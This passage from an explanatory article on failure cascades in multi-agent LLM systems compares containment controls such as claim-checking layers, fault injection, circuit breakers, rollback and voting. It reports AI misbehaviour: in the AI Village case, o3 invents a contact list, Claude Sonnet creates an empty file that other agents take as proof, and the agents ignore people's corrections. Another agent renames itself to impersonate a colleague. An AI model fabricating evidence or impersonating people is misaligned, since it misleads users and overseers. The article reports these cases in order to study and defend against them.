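| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| A guardrail that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
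| Limits on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The guardrail and the limits look fairly good in the first column, but they kept most products clean by stopping the team from finishing. Holding back individual claims damaged the work far less.

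Strict mode adds little over Speed for the extra tokens it uses. It produces about five more clean products per hundred runs but uses about 36,000 more tokens per run, or very roughly 700,000 tokens for each further infection it prevents. That may be justified for a payroll but not for a restaurant recommendation.

The layer also performed worse than its average in some cases. In LangGraph, Speed mode kept only 58% of products clean when the false claim was presented as company policy. When it was presented as an urgent security fix, all three modes kept 77% clean, so the extra checks made no difference. Xie and colleagues built the reference store themselves and planted only one claim per run. The layer would probably catch a smaller share of unexpected errors.

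They also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. Without the step that blocks red claims, the layer detected false claims but still delivered them. Only 3% of products stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence, and this version used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended system. In the adoption model, detection lowers $\beta$ or raises $\delta$ only if the system acts on what it detects.

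### Sending help to the right agent

A cheaper approach is to help only the agent that needs it most. The model by Yu and colleagues, REPA, can estimate which one that is. Let $\Delta h_v$ be the drop in the quality of agent $v$'s work compared with a reference run. Some of this drop may come from bad input, so REPA subtracts the part that the drops of upstream agents would explain:

$$r_v=\max\Bigl(0,\;\Delta h_v-\sum_u w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Bigr).$$

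The weight $w_{vu}$ is the estimated share of agent $u$'s drop in quality that carries over to agent $v$. As an invented example, suppose the researcher's quality drops by 0.5 and the coder's by 0.6, with a weight of 0.8 from researcher to coder. The coder's drop is larger, but bad input explains 0.4 of it (0.8 × 0.5), so the coder's score is only 0.2. The researcher has no upstream agent, so its score is the full 0.5 and it should get the help.

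In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled some agents' functions, then used each method to choose one agent whose original instructions would be restored. Restoring the agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, compared with 32% for the intact teams. In another test, REPA identified a disabled agent in 77% of cases, against 43% for a rule that picks the largest local change, and produced fewer false alarms.

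REPA was then used to decide which agent should receive documents retrieved for the question. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Compared with giving the documents to every agent, it used only 55% to 60% as many tokens and was 4 points more accurate on Qwen3.5-122B, but it was 2 points less accurate on Qwen3.5-9B and more than 2 points less accurate on Qwen2.5-14B.

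The 19-point gain comes from runs without planted errors, so it shows that well-placed evidence improves answers, not that it stops a cascade. REPA also requires measuring each agent in paired runs first, and Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent. A company that changes its agents every week would have to repeat this often.

### Planting faults to compare designs

Engineers can compare designs by planting the same faults in each, a method called fault injection. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for doing this in teams of language-model agents. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, describes it as the first systematic one. *Risks and Controls* recommends injecting a broad range of faults, including missing agents, late replies, malformed messages and tools that contradict each other. The aim is to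 measure whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it.

The structure of a team can affect how much harm a faulty agent does. In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang et al. (2025) introduced mistakes into agents' responses on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also communicate with each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. Because the two workers can return work to each other, one has a chance to catch the other's mistake and have it fixed. An agent in a one-way chain can't send work back when it spots an earlier agent's mistake.

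Huang and colleagues also let agents challenge one another's outputs and added an inspector that reviews and corrects messages. This recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. However, a planted mistake in a programming or mathematics task often contradicts something the other agents can work out, while the overtime threshold doesn't.

### Circuit breakers and compartments

A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a component that keeps failing. Normally it lets calls through and counts the failures. When the count passes a set limit, the breaker "opens" and rejects every call immediately, which takes load off the failing component and saves callers from waiting. After a pause it lets a few calls through as a test, and if they succeed, it "closes" and lets all calls through again. A retry budget, by contrast, only limits how many times an agent can retry a failing service.

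For visible faults, the breaker works as well with agents as with other software. For silent faults, it needs something to count, such as the reviewer's rejections. Suppose a payroll department's researcher agent writes hundreds of notes. The reviewer normally rejects 5% of them, but 30% once an important source has gone out of date. The breaker counts rejections among the latest 20 notes.

| The breaker opens after | Chance of opening at the normal 5% | Chance of missing the rise to 30% |
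|---|---|---|
| 3 rejections in 20 | 7.5% | 4% |
| 5 rejections in 20 | 0.3% | 24% |

A lower limit catches more real problems but interrupts legitimate work more often. Neither limit helps if the reviewer can't recognise the wrong notes, or if one wrong note in a small job does all the harm before there is anything to count.

A breaker also works only within its operator's own system, so no single operator can stop a cascade that spreads between companies through a shared marketplace or identity provider. *Risks and Controls* notes that stock exchanges have breakers for such cascades, but that no body has yet brought agent platform operators together to agree on one. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other companies' business.

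Compartments limit the damage from a fault even before it is detected. The designer divides the agents into groups, each with its own context, permissions and budget. Information passes between groups only through a checkpoint, where software or a person can examine it. Suppose twelve agents share one context and all of them adopt an error. If they instead work in three groups of four, and the error gets past each checkpoint one time in five, it reaches 5.6 agents on average.

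Compartments slow the spread of useful information as well as errors, and each handoff between groups can lose information. They also don't contain an error in the original request, because every group receives a copy of the request. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, an error in the shared input did many times more damage than one given to a single agent.

### Checkpoints and the domino effect

A checkpoint can also mean a saved copy of an agent's state, which an operator can restore after a fault. The rest of this section uses the word in this sense. With several agents, the saved copies have to match, and they may not if, for example, the coder and the reviewer save their states at different times.

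| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Both agents save a checkpoint |
| 9:10 | The reviewer sends the coder a list of test cases |
| 9:20 | The coder saves a checkpoint |
| 9:30 | The coder sends the reviewer its code |
| 9:40 | The reviewer saves a checkpoint |
| 9:50 | The reviewer sends the coder its comments |
| 10:00 | The coder saves a checkpoint |
| 10:10 | A fault corrupts the reviewer's state |

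The operator rolls the reviewer back to 9:40. The reviewer hadn't written its comments by then, but the coder has already used them, so the coder has to go back to 9:20. At 9:20 the coder hadn't sent its code, but the reviewer's 9:40 checkpoint contains it, so the reviewer has to go back to 9:00. At 9:00 the reviewer hadn't sent the test cases that the coder's 9:20 checkpoint contains, so the coder has to go back to 9:00 too. Both agents lose 70 minutes of work, although the reviewer's latest checkpoint was only half an hour old. Computer scientists call this the domino effect.

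One remedy is for all the agents to save at the same moment, when no message is in transit, but then they all have to wait for the slowest one. Another is to keep a log of messages and replay them after a rollback, so that the restored reviewer sends the same comments as before. This often works with ordinary software, because the same program with the same input produces the same output. A language model may write different comments the second time, so the system has to deliver the recorded message instead of letting the agent write a new one.

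The same variation makes repeated actions harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent may repeat a payment request in a slightly different form. If the bank derives the payment's identifier from the text of the request, the two identifiers won't match and the bank will pay twice.

Rollback also can't undo what an agent has done outside its own state. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would leave the account with the wrong name.

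The annotating model classified 35 of the 95 failed runs as recoverable by restoring one agent's state. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the mistake. Silent faults also make it hard to find the right checkpoint. If an error enters in the first fifth of a run and shows only near the end, all the recent checkpoints contain it.

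### Three voters, one blind spot

Redundancy means having several components do the same job, so that the others can make up for one that fails. Suppose three researchers look up the overtime threshold, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the orchestrator takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent and wrong researchers give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong with probability

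$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3\approx0.0073,$$

or about 0.7%. That is a sevenfold improvement for three times the cost.

Now suppose one percentage point of each researcher's 5% comes from a fault that all three share, such as the outdated page. Each still has an overall error rate of 5%, so in the other 99% of cases it is wrong with probability $q=0.04/0.99\approx0.0404$. The majority is then wrong with probability

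$$0.01+0.99\,\bigl[3q^2(1-q)+q^3\bigr]\approx0.0147,$$

or about 1.5%, twice the earlier figure. More voters hardly help. With five, the rate would drop to 0.1% if the errors were independent, but with the shared fault it stays just above 1%, and no number of voters can bring it lower.

Models are likely to share faults. *Risks and Controls* cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement may not come from how the models were made. Shared errors harm a vote equally whatever their cause, because the count doesn't show whether the majority is right.

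If the wrong answers differ, the orchestrator can at least detect that the vote has failed. For example, if three researchers report 40, 38 and 35 hours, it has a reason to stop.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes giving more weight to agents with higher confidence. It draws on research into Byzantine faults, in which a component can behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different recipients. Weighting should help when the mistaken agents have low confidence, but not when three research agents are all confident in the same error because they read it on the same official-looking page.

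Using models from different companies, as is usually advised, should remove some shared faults, but it doesn't prevent agents from misleading one another after they start work. *Risks and Controls* describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The voters in a redundant design should therefore answer before they see one another's answers, and preferably use different sources as well as different models.

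### Can safeguards cause accidents?

All these controls add parts to the system, and Perrow thought this was often a mistake. A safeguard can fail like any other component, and it can interact with the rest of the system in ways nobody planned. It may also encourage people to run the system faster or closer to its limits. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate that the designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

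Other researchers drew a more hopeful conclusion from organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which they called high-reliability organisations. They found that staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem took charge. On a carrier, even a junior crew member can stop a landing that looks unsafe. On this view, redundancy works if people stay alert.

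Dulac and colleagues object that some of these organisations are safe because their designers made them less tightly coupled, which supports Perrow's diagnosis more than it refutes it. The hopeful view is also harder to apply to agents because it depends on people who notice when something is slightly wrong and act on it. In the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, agents had the contradicting evidence and nearly always carried on. Adding a second agent to check the first copies the structure of a carrier crew, but not the crew's habit of noticing small problems and acting on them.

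Agent systems already have accidents of the kind Perrow described. The content filter that crashed Magentic-One's orchestrator was a safeguard, and the surrounding software hid the fault by returning a fallback answer. The blog tianpan.co (2026) reports another possible case from the ReliabilityBench benchmark. Agents that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 80.9% of planted faults, compared with 67.3% for agents that also reflected on their own mistakes. The blog attributes the difference to the extra step, but this is a second-hand account, and the two kinds of agent may differ in other ways.

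But safeguards don't always make things worse. The claim layer adds several components and still kept most products clean. Perrow's objection is best taken as a reason to test the safeguard along with the system, by switching the checker off, delaying it, or giving it a wrong reference fact and seeing what the agents do. It is also a reason to prefer safeguards that fail visibly. If Magentic-One's software had reported "no answer" after the crash, it would have needed less code and done less harm.

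### Tested and recommended controls

*Risks and Controls* (August 2026) has one of the fullest lists of controls for agent cascades. It presents them as options and tests none of them. The table lists the paper's main suggestions alongside evidence from other work.

| Control | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields at handoffs | Tested. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, they kept many more prohibitions intact | Someone has to design the fields, and they can hold wrong values |
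| Checks on messages between agents | Tested. The layer by Xie and colleagues kept 89% to 94% of products free of a planted claim | About 21,000 to 58,000 tokens per clean product |
| An independent check of the result against the user's request | Mostly recommended. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent judge could have reached 74% of failures | More model calls, and a checker that may share the agents' blind spots |
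| Labels that show where a shared fact came from | Recommended. Wang and colleagues judged that they could have reached 38% of failures | Record-keeping for every important claim |
| Different models in one team | Recommended. The AI Village team was mixed, and the false belief still spread | Several suppliers, and more combinations to test |
| Rollback to the last good state | Recommended. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring one agent would have been enough in 35 of 95 failures | Storage, lost work and matching checkpoints |
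| A fixed workflow in place of free agents | Recommended | Less flexibility when something unexpected happens |

Tests of these controls have mostly used short jobs with one planted fault at a time. How well the controls would work together is unknown. For example, a claim layer might make a vote less useful if it gives all the voters the same "confirmed" fact.

The fixed workflow may be the best design on the list for the payroll company. The overtime threshold is a single number that rarely changes, so a program could read it from a table that the payroll manager approves once a year. The job would then not involve the researcher, whose web search turned up an outdated page.
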